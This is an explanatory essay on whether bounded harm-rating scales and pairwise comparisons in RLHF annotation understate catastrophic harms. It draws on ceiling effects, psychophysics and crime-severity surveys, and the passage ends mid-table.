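# Whether bounded rating scales in human feedback hide the severity of extreme harms

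## How human judgements of harm become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgements of its answers. It suits goals, such as avoiding harm, that people can recognise more easily than they can write down as a formula. The people who judge, called annotators, are mostly paid contractors. They either rate an answer on a short scale or pick the better of two answers. A bounded scale has a fixed highest value, so annotators cannot rate any harm above it, and a choice between two answers shows which is better but not by how much. Either format may therefore record a serious harm and a catastrophic one in the same way.

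### From a judgement to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, using a method that Lambert (2026) treats as canonical in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. In the first stage, they wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3, an earlier language model, to imitate those answers. In the second stage, the model produced four to nine answers to a prompt and a contractor ranked them. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. OpenAI used these pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, so that the preferred answer in a pair tends to get the higher number. In the third stage, the language model answered prompts, the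 reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

Contractors do not judge the answers during that third stage, so human judgement affects training there only through the reward model's score. If the contractors' records omit how bad a harm was, the reward can reflect its severity only if the reward model gets that information elsewhere, for instance from the underlying network's earlier training on text.

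Some developers now skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs. Many replace part of the human judging with judgements by another AI model. According to Lambert, nobody outside the leading companies knows the exact mix of human and AI judgements, though those companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the text used in reinforcement learning. An AI judge that scores out of five is limited by the top of the scale, just as a person is.

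### Three ways of asking

An annotator can rate one answer by itself, for example by answering "How harmful is this answer, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful)?" Choosing among a few ordered, labelled categories like these is called a Likert-style rating. Some scales are finer. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100, though they were rating users' requests, not a model's answers. The scale's anchors, examples that fix the meaning of a point, were a question about today's weather in Seattle at 0 and a question about how to traffic children across borders at 100. Ouyang and colleagues used a coarser scale for harm when they evaluated their models. Their contractors rated overall quality from 1 to 7 but answered only yes or no on whether an answer "gives harmful advice", which is in effect a bounded scale with two points.

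The second format is the pairwise comparison, in which raters choose the more harmful of two answers. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used almost exactly this format in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers at Anthropic tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, saw two responses at each turn, and chose the worse one. Anthropic largely left the meaning of "harmful" to the workers' intuitions.

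A graded preference records which response is better and roughly by how much. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) used four levels: significantly better, better, slightly better, and negligibly better. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used three levels in each direction, from −3 where the first response is "much better" to 3 where the second is. They filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses before annotation began, so "much better" in their data is meant to indicate a wide gap in quality rather than harm.

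In all of these datasets, annotators compare two replies to the same prompt. They never compare, for example, a reply to a question about medicines with a reply to a question about explosives.

### Severity, probability and disapproval

Severity here means how bad a harm is if it happens, as distinct from how likely it is to happen. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces this distinction to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advises anyone trying to avoid an evil to weigh both the evil itself and its probability. The EU's AI Act also treats the two separately, defining risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*).

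An annotator judging how harmful an answer is must guess what the user will do with it. Ouyang and colleagues at first had contractors mark answers as "potentially harmful", but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the output.

Disapproval also differs from severity, since people can disapprove strongly of a reply that does little damage and hardly at all of a polite mistake that kills someone. Ratings of "harmfulness" may well mix the two. Li and colleagues told participants to place each prompt between the anchors using their own values and judgement. Prompts that touched on fundamental rights and fairness drew higher ratings, as did prompts about direct and imminent danger. A violation of rights can also be a severe harm, so the ratings don't show whether participants were judging severity or expressing disapproval.

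Three cases illustrate these distinctions. In the first, a user shares a poem and the model replies with an insult. In the second, a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, the model wrongly says yes, and the user dies. In the third, the model gives a user real help with a weapon, and the weapon kills 3,000 people. We assume that all three harms occur, so the cases differ in severity but not in probability. The insult is the rudest of the three responses but by far the least severe harm, while the advice about medicines may be courteous.

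The table shows invented but plausible records from one annotator. In the last two rows, the annotator compares the bad answer with a harmless answer to the same prompt.

| Format | Insulting reply | Advice that leads to one death | Help that leads to thousands of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rating, 1 to 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Harm rating, 0 to 100 | 20 | 80 | 97 |
| "Gives harmful advice" | no | yes | yes |
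| Pairwise comparison | harmless answer wins | harmless answer wins | harmless answer wins |
| Graded preference | harmless answer better | harmless answer significantly better | harmless answer significantly better |

Only the 0 to 100 scale separates the last two columns, and the pairwise comparison does not even separate the insult from the mass killing. The wording of a scale also matters. In Lambert's example of a five-point quality scale, the top mark is for answers that are "correct, clear, and notably helpful", which, read literally, also describes competent help with a weapon. Meta kept helpfulness and safety separate for this kind of reason. *Llama 2* gives the example of detailed bomb-making instructions, which an annotator could call helpful but which its guidelines count as unsafe.

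### Ceiling effects and compression

The table shows two ways that ratings can lose information about severity. One is a ceiling effect, in which cases of unequal severity all receive the scale's highest value. On the five-point scale, the single death already gets a 5, so the 3,000 deaths can't be rated any higher. An anchor can make a scale reach its ceiling at a less severe harm than its range suggests. In *PluriHarms*, a participant who takes the top anchor literally must give 100 to a request for help in trafficking children, and can't give a higher rating to anything worse.

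Compression happens below the ceiling, where cases still get different ratings but large differences in severity become small differences in rating. In the second row of the table, the insult and the single death are 60 points apart, and the single death and 3,000 deaths are 17 points apart.

Those two figures for deaths follow a simple rule, and the rule helps to show why the distinction matters. Let the annotator's rating be

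$$\text{rating} = 80 + 5\log_{10}(\text{deaths}),$$

with a maximum of 100. One death gets 80, a thousand get 95, and ten thousand get 100. Up to that point anyone who knew the rule could run it backwards and recover the number of deaths from the rating. Past that point nobody could, since ten thousand deaths and ten million both get 100. So compression is in principle reversible and a ceiling is not.

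In practice, reversing the rule to recover the size of a harm from its rating magnifies small errors. If an annotator writes 90 where the rule gives 95, reversing it gives a hundred deaths instead of a thousand. Coarse categories lose more information. Dividing the same scale into five equal bands turns every rating from 80 to 100 into a 5, so very different harms that were only a few points apart on the fine scale can get the same rating.

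### What the numbers on a scale mean

Even when two ratings differ, the meaning of the size of that difference is a separate question. The usual vocabulary for discussing it comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, who in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorted scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing what they measure.

On an ordinal scale, only order carries meaning. Mineral hardness is an example, since any set of numbers that keeps the minerals in the same order works equally well. On an interval scale, differences also carry meaning. Temperature in Celsius can be converted to Fahrenheit by changing the unit and shifting the zero, but because the zero is arbitrary, it makes no sense to call 20 degrees twice as warm as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so ratios carry meaning too. Four feet is twice as long as two feet, and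 the ratio is the same when both are measured in inches.

Which of two models looks more harmful on average can depend on the numbers assigned to the rating categories. Suppose one model's two answers receive harm ratings of 4 and 4, and another's receive 2 and 5. The averages are 4 and 3.5, so the first model looks worse. If the scale is only ordinal, however, the top category can be labelled 50 instead of 5, because the order stays the same. The averages are then 4 and 26, and the second model looks far worse. Nobody can tell from the ratings alone which set of labels is right.

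Stevens did not want to forbid averages of ordinal data, which are often useful. He noted that they go wrong to the extent that the steps of the scale are unequal, and the worry with extreme harms is that the last step is much larger than the others. Statisticians have argued over his scheme ever since, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to its use in the design of statistical software. The calculation above assumes only that nobody has fixed the size of the last step, so it does not depend on accepting the whole scheme.

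An interval scale is enough for training, provided that its unit stays the same from one prompt to the next. The third stage of the recipe raises the average reward, and adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change which model has the highest average. The zero of the reward is a convention, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the contractors' own answers scored 0 on average. But differences on an interval scale do have a true zero, so if one measures each harm as the drop in reward from a harmless answer, it makes sense to call one drop a thousand times another.

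In cardinal feedback, the size of a difference carries meaning. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, require an improvement of 5 in reward to be worth exactly five improvements of 1. They argue that Likert-style ratings do not meet this requirement, since a 1 out of 5 is not meaningfully a fifth as good as a 5 out of 5. Other methods aim to capture more information about size. In magnitude estimation, for example, people choose any positive numbers so that the ratios between them match the ratios between perceived intensities.

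### Three places where severity can disappear

Whether bounded formats hide the severity of extreme harms is really three questions, and the answers need not agree.

Annotators may know that 3,000 deaths are worse than one but have no way to record the difference on a bounded scale. They may instead have no stable sense of how much worse 3,000 deaths are, in which case a longer scale would mostly collect noise.

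Even if annotators record a difference in severity, the reward model may not learn it. Training minimises a loss, a formula that measures how badly the model's scores fit the annotators' records, and this formula can leave out part of a record. Bai and colleagues let workers indicate how strongly they preferred a response, but used this information only to drop the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. A loss can also produce differences in reward whose sizes no annotator specified. Under the common Bradley–Terry model, for example, the gap between two rewards reflects how reliably people prefer one answer to the other.

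Losing the difference in severity might not change how the trained model behaves. A model that learns never to insult anyone, never to give deadly advice and never to help with weapons will avoid all three, whether or not its training recorded which is worst. The difference matters when training cannot remove every failure and has to trade one against another. Whitfill and Slocum point out that ordinary comparison data records a repair to a critical safety flaw and a small improvement in wording as one win each. If one version of a model avoids ten insulting replies and another avoids one reply that helps to kill 3,000 people, a count of wins favours the first version by ten to one.

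## What happens at the top of a harm rating scale

An annotator rating a harm decides what the lowest and highest values of the scale stand for and places the case between them. Any harm more severe than what the highest value stands for also gets the highest value.

In symbols,

$$r = \min(\text{top},\; g(s)),$$

where $s$ is the severity that the annotator perceives, $g$ is the annotator's rule for turning severity into a position on the scale, and $r$ is the rating on record. The rule $g$ is increasing, so a worse harm always has a higher position. Taking the minimum then cuts off every position above the top.

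Suppose that an annotator measures severity $s$ in deaths and uses the rule $g(s) = 2 + \log_{10} s$ to position harms on a scale from 1 to 5. A harm that kills 10 people has position 3 and gets a 3. A harm that kills 1,000 has position 5 and gets a 5. A harm that kills 1,000,000 has position 8, but it also gets a 5 because that is the highest rating. The increase from a thousand deaths to a million therefore doesn't change the rating, even though it is much larger than the increase from ten to a thousand, which raises the rating by two points.

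The annotator could avoid this by letting 5 stand for a million deaths. The rule $g(s) = 1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\log_{10} s$ does that. It puts the same three harms at about 1.7, 3 and 5, which round to distinct ratings of 2, 3 and 5. But the scale still has only five values, so the rest of it becomes much coarser. A 3 covers anything from about 180 deaths to 5,600, and every harm from an insult up to five deaths gets a 1.

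Unless the instructions define the top of a harm scale, annotators often decide for themselves what it means, so two people who perceive the same severity can record different numbers. The same happens on a pain scale that ends at "the worst pain imaginable", because each person has their own idea of the extreme.

### What the top category covers

Li and colleagues fixed the top of their 0 to 100 scale with one example, the question about trafficking children. Other designers describe the top in words. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) used a five-point scale to collect 82,256 human ratings of eight models' answers to 726 prompts, which professional testers wrote to provoke harmful output. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to rate, from 1 to 7, the harm that could follow from a chatbot's advice on health and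 money. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) also used an AI model, with a scale from 0 to 10 for harmful requests that combine text and images. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built a test for reward models from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels the harm in each answer from 0 to 3.

| Source | Scale | What receives the highest values |
|---|---|---|
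| Li and colleagues | 0 to 100 | 100: maximum potential harm, with the child-trafficking question as the example |
| Ford and colleagues | 1 to 5 | 5: "severe harm with potentially irreversible or highly damaging consequences" |
| Kempermann and colleagues | 1 to 7 | 7: death, permanent disability, complete financial ruin |
| Shi and colleagues | 0 to 10 | 7 to 10: lethal or catastrophic outcomes |
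| Huo and colleagues | 0 to 3 | 3: the most harmful level, which their test merges with level 2 |

On the 1 to 7 scale, one death already gets a 7, the same as losing all one's money. This ceiling makes sense for personal advice, where the harm usually falls on one user or household, but anyone who used the scale for weapons or infrastructure could not rate a thousand deaths higher than one. Kempermann and colleagues' AI judge scores the likelihood of harm separately from its severity, so a deadly but improbable outcome still gets a 7 for severity.

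Ford and colleagues define their top category more loosely. A harm qualifies if it is severe and "highly damaging", even if people can eventually recover from it, so a ruined business and a mass poisoning could both get a 5. The MME-Safety scale has four scores for lethal and catastrophic harm, but a single description covers all four. Whether ten deaths and ten thousand get different scores therefore depends on how the scorer, OpenAI's GPT-4o, divides that range.

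Merging harm levels can also hide severity after it has been recorded. For the easy version of their test, Huo and colleagues merged levels 1, 2 and 3 into a single "harmful" label, reasoning that the three convey similar meanings. In the hard version they merged only 2 and 3. They had practical reasons, including a better balance between the categories, but neither version tests whether a reward model can tell the worst level from the one below it. Many benchmarks don't record levels of severity in the first place. Of the six earlier multimodal safety benchmarks in Shi and colleagues' comparison, four record no severity and one records only yes or no.

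### How often annotators reach the top

In Ford and colleagues' data, 8.8% of all ratings are 5s. Two-thirds are 1s, for answers that the annotators considered harmless, and 26% of the remaining ratings are 5s. The share of all ratings that are 5s varies widely by model, from 1.4% for GPT-5 to 22.5% for Pixtral 12B, an open model from Mistral.

The ratings come from two rounds that used the same prompts. In the first, 17 annotators rated four models, and in the second, 12 annotators rated those models' successors. Adding up the published counts for each round gives two quite different patterns.

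| Rating | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (not at all harmful) | 31,892 | 23,125 |
| 2 (mildly harmful) | 3,050 | 3,771 |
| 3 (moderately harmful) | 4,085 | 2,959 |
| 4 (very harmful) | 3,379 | 2,790 |
| 5 (extremely harmful) | 5,002 | 2,203 |

In the first round, 5s outnumber 4s for all four models. A ceiling would produce this pattern, because the top category would include every answer that a longer scale would rate 6 or higher. But the testers were trying to provoke serious harm, so many answers may have deserved a 5 and no more. In the second round, each harmful category is rarer than the one below it. The newer models may have given fewer extreme answers, or the second group of annotators may have reserved the top category for worse cases.

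The annotators mostly agreed with each other, and when they disagreed, their ratings usually differed by one step. At the top of the scale, however, matching ratings can hide large differences in judged severity. If one annotator pictures a thousand deaths and another pictures a million, both write 5, and their ratings count as a perfect match in a reliability statistic.

On finer scales, there is less evidence of how many ratings reach the maximum. GPT-4o put 30.8% of the MME-Safety samples in the 7 to 10 band. In *PluriHarms*, Li and colleagues added three clearly harmful requests, including one about which skyscrapers to bomb, as a baseline for their own prompts. These averaged 92 out of 100, which leaves eight points for anything worse. That average could mean that everyone placed the requests a little below the child-trafficking anchor, or that nine people in ten gave 100 and one in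 ten gave 20. In the second case, a far deadlier request would have averaged about the same, because most participants had already given the maximum.

A researcher could test directly whether annotators compress their ratings of extreme harms by showing the same people harms of known size, such as 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000 deaths, and checking whether the ratings keep rising. Neither Li and colleagues nor Ford and colleagues had an independent measure of size, so their data are consistent with a ceiling but don't establish one.

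### Why the other cases matter

An annotator's rule $g$ also changes with the company a case keeps. The psychologist Allen Parducci gave the classic account of this in the 1960s, in his range-frequency theory. According to the theory, people rate a case partly by where it lies between the mildest and the most extreme case in the set, and partly by how many of the other cases it exceeds. The frequency part captures a tendency to use every category about equally often. The position of a case on the scale, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, is

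$$J = wR + (1-w)F, \qquad R = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}, \qquad F = \frac{\text{rank} - 1}{N - 1},$$

where $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest perceived severities in the set, $N$ is the number of cases, the rank counts up from the mildest, and $w$ is the weight on the range. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rating is $1 + 4J$.

The table shows one harm, with a perceived severity of 3 in arbitrary units, in three sets of five cases. The two parts have equal weight.

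| Perceived severities in the set | R | F | Rating of the harm at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 6 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.5 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

The same harm's rating falls from 5 to 3.5 when a much worse case joins the set, and to 2.5 when the cases around it also become more severe. The worst case in any set gets the top rating. So if one annotator rates insults and another rates requests about weapons, the theory predicts that both will use the whole scale, and the worst insult will get the same 5 as the worst weapons request.

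The frequency part especially affects ratings of rare extreme harms. If nearly all the cases in a dataset are mild or moderate, annotators who spread them evenly over the categories will already have used 4 and 5 for moderate harms by the time a catastrophic one appears. *PluriHarms* has roughly this distribution, because Li and colleagues wanted borderline cases that people disagree about. They had an AI model write eleven versions of each of 5,692 prompts, at harm levels from 0 to 1. They then aimed to select 64% of prompts from levels 0.4 to 0.6 and only 1% from level 1, which is one or two prompts in a set of 150.

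Even those levels are relative to a topic. The AI model's instructions gave a request for fake one-star reviews of a café as an example of level 1, and the model put a guide to smuggling and selling illegal guns at level 1 for another topic. When people rated the prompts side by side, their ratings only partly matched the levels, with a rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. Some of the mismatch may be because participants compared harms across topics, which the levels were not meant to do.

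*PluriHarms* guards against some effects of context. Its anchors gave all 100 participants the same end points, and everyone rated the same 150 prompts in random order. Annotators who receive different batches and no anchors lack both protections.

### How steady the ratings are

Small differences near the top of a fine scale are informative only if the ratings are consistent, and there is evidence that many are not. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reanalysed the *PluriHarms* ratings and found three pairs of prompts that were the same request in different words. In 281 cases, one person had rated both prompts in a pair. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of these cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One participant gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another request for essentially the same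 thing.

With so few pairs, the percentages depend heavily on which prompts matched and on whether the participants saw them as equivalent. The tolerance of 15 points is also large for this purpose. Under the earlier rule for the 0 to 100 scale, five points stand for a tenfold difference in deaths, so 15 points stand for a thousandfold difference. Ratings that count as consistent could therefore be too imprecise to distinguish one death from a thousand.

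The usual remedy for careless ratings is to average over many people, which works when errors above and below the considered rating balance out. But someone whose considered rating would be 100, the top of the scale, can only err downwards, so careless ratings pull the average for the worst harms towards the middle and compress the scale further.

Ghafouri and colleagues also split the participants at the median by consistency and found that the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points higher on average. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped in 18.6% of cases. Their abstract describes the 13.2 points as a shift caused by this filtering, but their analysis gives it as the gap between the two halves. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one raises the overall average by half the gap, or about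 6.6 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign that unreliable annotators make harm judgements too permissive. But the scale's ceiling could explain part of the pattern. A participant who gives 100 to almost everything harmful will look very consistent, because most of those ratings are identical. Filtering for consistency would then favour the participants who use the top of the scale most freely, and their ratings distinguish least between extreme harms. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

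### What an average of ratings assumes

Evaluators often compare models by their average ratings, which treats the steps of the scale as equal. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, object that nobody can verify whether annotators see them as equal. They cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers with such scales treated the steps as equal, and only one gave a reason.

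They also prove that averages can reverse an annotator's true preference even if the steps are equal, because annotators have to round. Suppose annotators round up. One model gives two answers whose harm is 2.9 each, so both get a 3. Another gives answers whose harm is 2.1 and 3.1, which get a 3 and a 4. The first model does more harm on average, 2.9 against 2.6, but the second has the worse average rating, 3.5 against 3. Rounding can distort each rating by at most one point, so such a reversal can happen only when the true averages are less than a point apart.

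That limit holds only if the scale covers the whole range of outcomes, so a ceiling removes it. The annotator who gives 3, 5 and 5 to harms of severity 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000 would give an average rating of 5 to a model with two answers of severity 1,000. The same annotator would give an average of 4 to a model with one answer of severity 10 and one of severity 1,000,000. The second model looks safer, although its average harm is about 500 times as great. If its worst answer were even more harmful, that gap would widen but neither average rating would change.

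Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested how much their objection matters in practice using stories, where ceilings are less important than they are for harm. They asked people to judge stories by humans and by four sizes of GPT-3, and expected five results, such as a preference for each larger model over the next smaller one. Averages from a five-point scale showed two of the five. When people instead estimated how likely they were to prefer one system's stories to another's, their answers showed all five. The test relies on a plausible assumption about preferences, that larger models write better stories.

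If one annotator uses only 0 to 10 on a 100-point scale and another uses only 90 to 100, the average of their ratings means little. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky draw on a result from economics that justifies averaging if everyone agrees on the best and worst possible outcomes and gives them the same two numbers. A translation task can come close to this, because evaluators can supply a correct and an incorrect translation as end points. For harm, a question about the weather works well enough as the bottom of the scale, but the top is hard to fix because someone can think of a worse example than almost any extreme harm. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend a finer scale, which reduces rounding but doesn't solve this problem.

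People use the same scale differently, even when it is anchored. Li and colleagues had the AI model GPT-4.1 predict how individual participants would rate new prompts. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average after seeing 100 of a person's own ratings, and by about 25 after seeing the group's average ratings for the same prompts. Some of that difference reflects disagreement about what is harmful, and some may reflect where people place their end points.

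Ford and colleagues did not assume equal steps between ratings in their main comparison of models. Their statistical model treats each rating as a sign of an underlying severity, estimates the boundaries between categories from the data, and allows some annotators to be stricter than others. This handles unequal steps, but for any answer in the top category, the data show only that its severity lies past the last boundary. The estimate of how far past depends on the shape of the distribution that the statistician assumes.

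In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) respond to worries about lost magnitudes by using only the order of severity to decide which types of harm need attention first. They argue that precise severity scores are often arbitrary or inconsistent, and point out that curators of the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, often rate the severity of the same incident differently. They report that their method's rankings stay stable when they add noise to the annotations.

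This is a good reason not to average numbers that nobody can defend, but it doesn't justify capping the scale. An annotator who ranks the three harms in the example puts a million deaths above a thousand, while both get the same rating on the five-point scale. But a ranking doesn't show how many insults would be as bad as one death.

Annotators don't always get the order right, either. Ghafouri and colleagues examined four pairs of prompts, judging one in each pair more harmful. In 7.9% of 392 cases, a participant rated the worse prompt more than 15 points below the milder one. One person gave 100 to a request for a scene in which children torment a stray cat, and 6 to a request for a scene in which they abuse a cat for days and injure it.

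## What magnitude estimation shows about category scales

In the 1950s Stevens developed magnitude estimation, which lets people report ratios with numbers of any size. Psychologists have compared these numbers with ordinary ratings of the same things and found that the two differ systematically.

### Asking for ratios

An experimenter usually starts with a reference stimulus and assigns it a number, called the modulus. If the modulus is 10, a tone that seems twice as loud as the reference should get 20, and one that seems half as loud should get 5. In other experiments, Stevens let people choose their own first number, so each person answered in a different unit.

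The geometric mean deals with the differing units. To find it, one multiplies all $n$ people's numbers together and takes the $n$th root. Suppose that everyone perceives stimulus $j$ as having magnitude $m_j$, but person $i$ multiplies every magnitude by a personal unit $u_i$. The geometric mean for that stimulus is

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} u_i m_j\right)^{1/n} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} u_i\right)^{1/n} m_j.$$

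The factor in front of $m_j$ is the same for every stimulus, so dividing one stimulus's mean by another's cancels it. This preserves the ratios between stimuli even though the raters did not agree on a unit.

The geometric mean can understate an extreme harm when few people recognize its severity. If nine people give a catastrophe 100 and a tenth gives it 1,000,000, the ordinary average is about 100,000 and the geometric mean is about 250. The lower figure is sensible if the tenth person was careless, but if only that person understood the size of the catastrophe, it leaves out most of the severity they reported.

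### The power law

Stevens (1957), in *On the psychophysical law*, proposed that perceived magnitude $\psi$ depends on physical intensity $I$ as

$$\psi = kI^a.$$

The constant $k$ only sets the unit, while the exponent $a$ depends on the kind of stimulus. Doubling the intensity multiplies the perceived magnitude by $2^a$, because $k$ cancels.

| Stimulus | Exponent | Perceived effect of doubling it | Increase needed to double the perceived effect |
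|---|---|---|---|
| Loudness of a tone (sound pressure) | 0.67 | 1.6 times | 2.8 times |
| Brightness of a patch of light in the dark | 0.33 | 1.3 times | 8.2 times |
| Electric shock (current through the fingers) | 3.5 | 11 times | 1.2 times |

An exponent below 1 compresses physical differences and an exponent above 1 expands them. The exponent also varies with the conditions: Stevens's value for brightness rises from 0.33 for a patch of light to 1 for a briefly flashing point.

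Stevens held that for quantities such as loudness, heaviness and duration, equal stimulus ratios produce equal sensation ratios. Under Gustav Fechner's older law, equal stimulus ratios produce equal sensation *differences*, which makes sensation a logarithmic function of intensity. The choice between these laws matters a good deal for ratings of harm.

### Ratings of the same stimuli

Stevens and his colleague Eugene Galanter compared the two methods in *Ratio scales and category scales for a dozen perceptual continua* (1957). People sorted stimuli into categories labeled with numbers or adjectives, and Stevens and Galanter plotted the results against magnitude estimates. Whenever the stimuli varied in amount, as with loudness, the curve was concave, with ratings rising more and more slowly as the magnitude estimates grew. Stevens treated pitch and position separately because they vary in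 kind or place rather than amount, and for them the relation can be linear. Severity of harm seems to vary in amount, so its ratings would probably follow a concave curve too.

How much a concave relation shrinks the top of the scale depends on the relation's shape. Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978) cite the psychologist Warren Torgerson's observation that the relation is often close to logarithmic. The table shows a logarithmic curve and a gentler square-root curve, both fitted to a scale from 1 to 5.

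| Magnitude estimate | Rating, logarithmic curve | Rating, square-root curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.33 | 1.28 |
| 100 | 3.67 | 2.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

On the logarithmic curve, the steps from 1 to 10 and from 100 to 1,000 each add 1.33 points, although the second step is a hundred times larger in magnitude. On the square-root curve, the step from 100 to 1,000 adds the most points, but each unit of magnitude in that step adds, on average, only a tenth as many points as a unit in the step from 1 to 10.

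Such a curve can reverse a comparison between two models even without rounding or a ceiling. Suppose one model gives two answers with harms of magnitude 1 and 1,000, and another gives two answers with harms of magnitude 100 each. The first model does about five times as much harm on average, but on the logarithmic curve its average rating is 3 and the second model's is 3.67, so the second looks worse. On the square-root curve the averages are 3 and 2.18, which puts the models in the right order. An evaluator who knows only that ratings are concave can't tell whether the average ratings rank the models correctly. The example also assumes that magnitude estimates measure harm correctly, which Stevens's critics deny.

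### The seriousness of crimes

The seriousness of a crime has no physical measure, but people can still say how many times more serious one crime is than another. The criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang asked people to make these judgements in *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964). They objected that the FBI's crime index added up offences without weights, so a hundred extra thefts raised it as much as a hundred extra murders. A count of wins in comparison data has the same defect because it gives every win equal weight.

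Sellin and Wolfgang wrote 141 one-sentence descriptions of offences, drawn from the Philadelphia police's crime code, and collected judgements from juvenile court judges, police officers and students. Students at the University of Pennsylvania then judged a final set of 21 offences, both on an 11-category scale and by unrestricted magnitude estimation. The category ratings were a concave function of the magnitude estimates, as in the sensory experiments.

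Wolfgang and three colleagues later designed a national survey using the method for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, and reported it in *The National Survey of Crime Severity* (1985). Between July and December 1977, Census Bureau interviewers questioned 51,623 adults out of 59,431 on their list. Another 1,384 people could not understand the task. The interviewers described a bicycle theft, gave it a score of 10, told people "There is no upper limit", and asked them to score other crimes in proportion. The survey covered 204 offences, spread over 12 versions of the questionnaire so that nobody judged more than about 25.

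Wolfgang and colleagues took geometric means and expressed them as multiples of the score for stealing one dollar. The lowest score was 0.2, for a child under 16 who skips school. The highest was 72.1, for a bomb in a public building that kills 20 people. The highest score was therefore about 360 times the lowest, though the ratio could be between 290 and 480 because 0.2 is rounded.

The bottom of that range depends partly on how the analysts handled zeros. People could give zero to anything they thought should not be a crime, but a single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so the analysts changed every zero to 1. If they had used 0.1 instead, truancy would have scored lower and the range would have been wider.

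The modulus, a bicycle theft that interviewers scored at 10, is another reason for caution. In a national trial of the survey in February 1977, people gave a $10 theft an average score of 41, which would make it about four times as serious as stealing the bicycle. The trial's scores for thefts of different sizes fit a power law with an exponent of 0.24, and on that curve a score of 10 corresponds to a theft of about three cents. It's hard to believe that anyone thought stealing a bicycle was as minor as stealing three cents. People probably used the bicycle to get started and then compared the crimes with each other, or they avoided the few whole numbers below 10. Either way, ratios to the modulus meant little, and the published scores leave the bicycle out.

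### One death and twenty

Because the scale had no top, people were free to score 20 deaths at 20 times one death. They came nowhere near it.

| Crime | No casualties mentioned, or none | One death | 20 deaths | 20 deaths relative to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb in a public building | 24.5 | 43.9 | 72.1 | 1.6 times |
| Factory waste in a city's water | 13.0 | 19.9 | 39.1 | 2.0 times |

Different people may have judged the different versions of each crime, which can distort comparisons between versions. A bomb that slightly injures 20 people scored lower than a bomb that slightly injures one person. But every questionnaire included both the bombing with 20 deaths and a fatal stabbing, which scored 35.7, so the same respondents judged 20 deaths by bombing to be about twice as serious as one death by stabbing.

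A power law drawn through the two fatal bombings has an exponent of about 0.17, half the exponent for the patch of light. On that curve, the number of deaths must rise about 66-fold for the score to double. Two points can't establish a curve, so this only illustrates how slowly the scores rise with deaths and doesn't predict scores for larger disasters.

Some of each score is for the act itself, since planting a bomb that hurts nobody scores 24.5. Even without those points, the later deaths count for far less than the first. The first death adds 19.4 points, and the next 19 add 28.2 in total, or about 1.5 each.

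One explanation is that respondents were not judging severity as distinct from disapproval. The interviewers asked how serious each crime was, and the answers depended heavily on who did what to whom:

| Crime | Deaths | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A man stabs his wife to death | 1 | 39.2 |
| A woman stabs her husband to death | 1 | 27.9 |
| A bomb explodes in a public building, hurting nobody | 0 | 24.5 |
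| A reckless driver kills someone | 1 | 19.5 |

The harmless bomb could not rank above the fatal car crash on a measure of how bad the outcome was. Blame could reasonably grow more slowly than the number of victims, especially when one act kills them all. In an earlier British study that Wolfgang and colleagues discuss, Wagner and Pease asked 222 people about two offences of the same kind, and 75% judged the pair less than twice as serious as one offence. They compared the two cases directly, so their answers look like a considered view rather than a numerical mistake. But a view about how much blame a second offence adds may not apply to how bad a second death is.

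### Putting a top on the scale

In the February 1977 trial, about 2,450 people scored crimes, some with no upper limit and others on a scale that stopped at 1,000. These are the geometric means.

| Offence | No upper limit | Scale up to 1,000 | Second column divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
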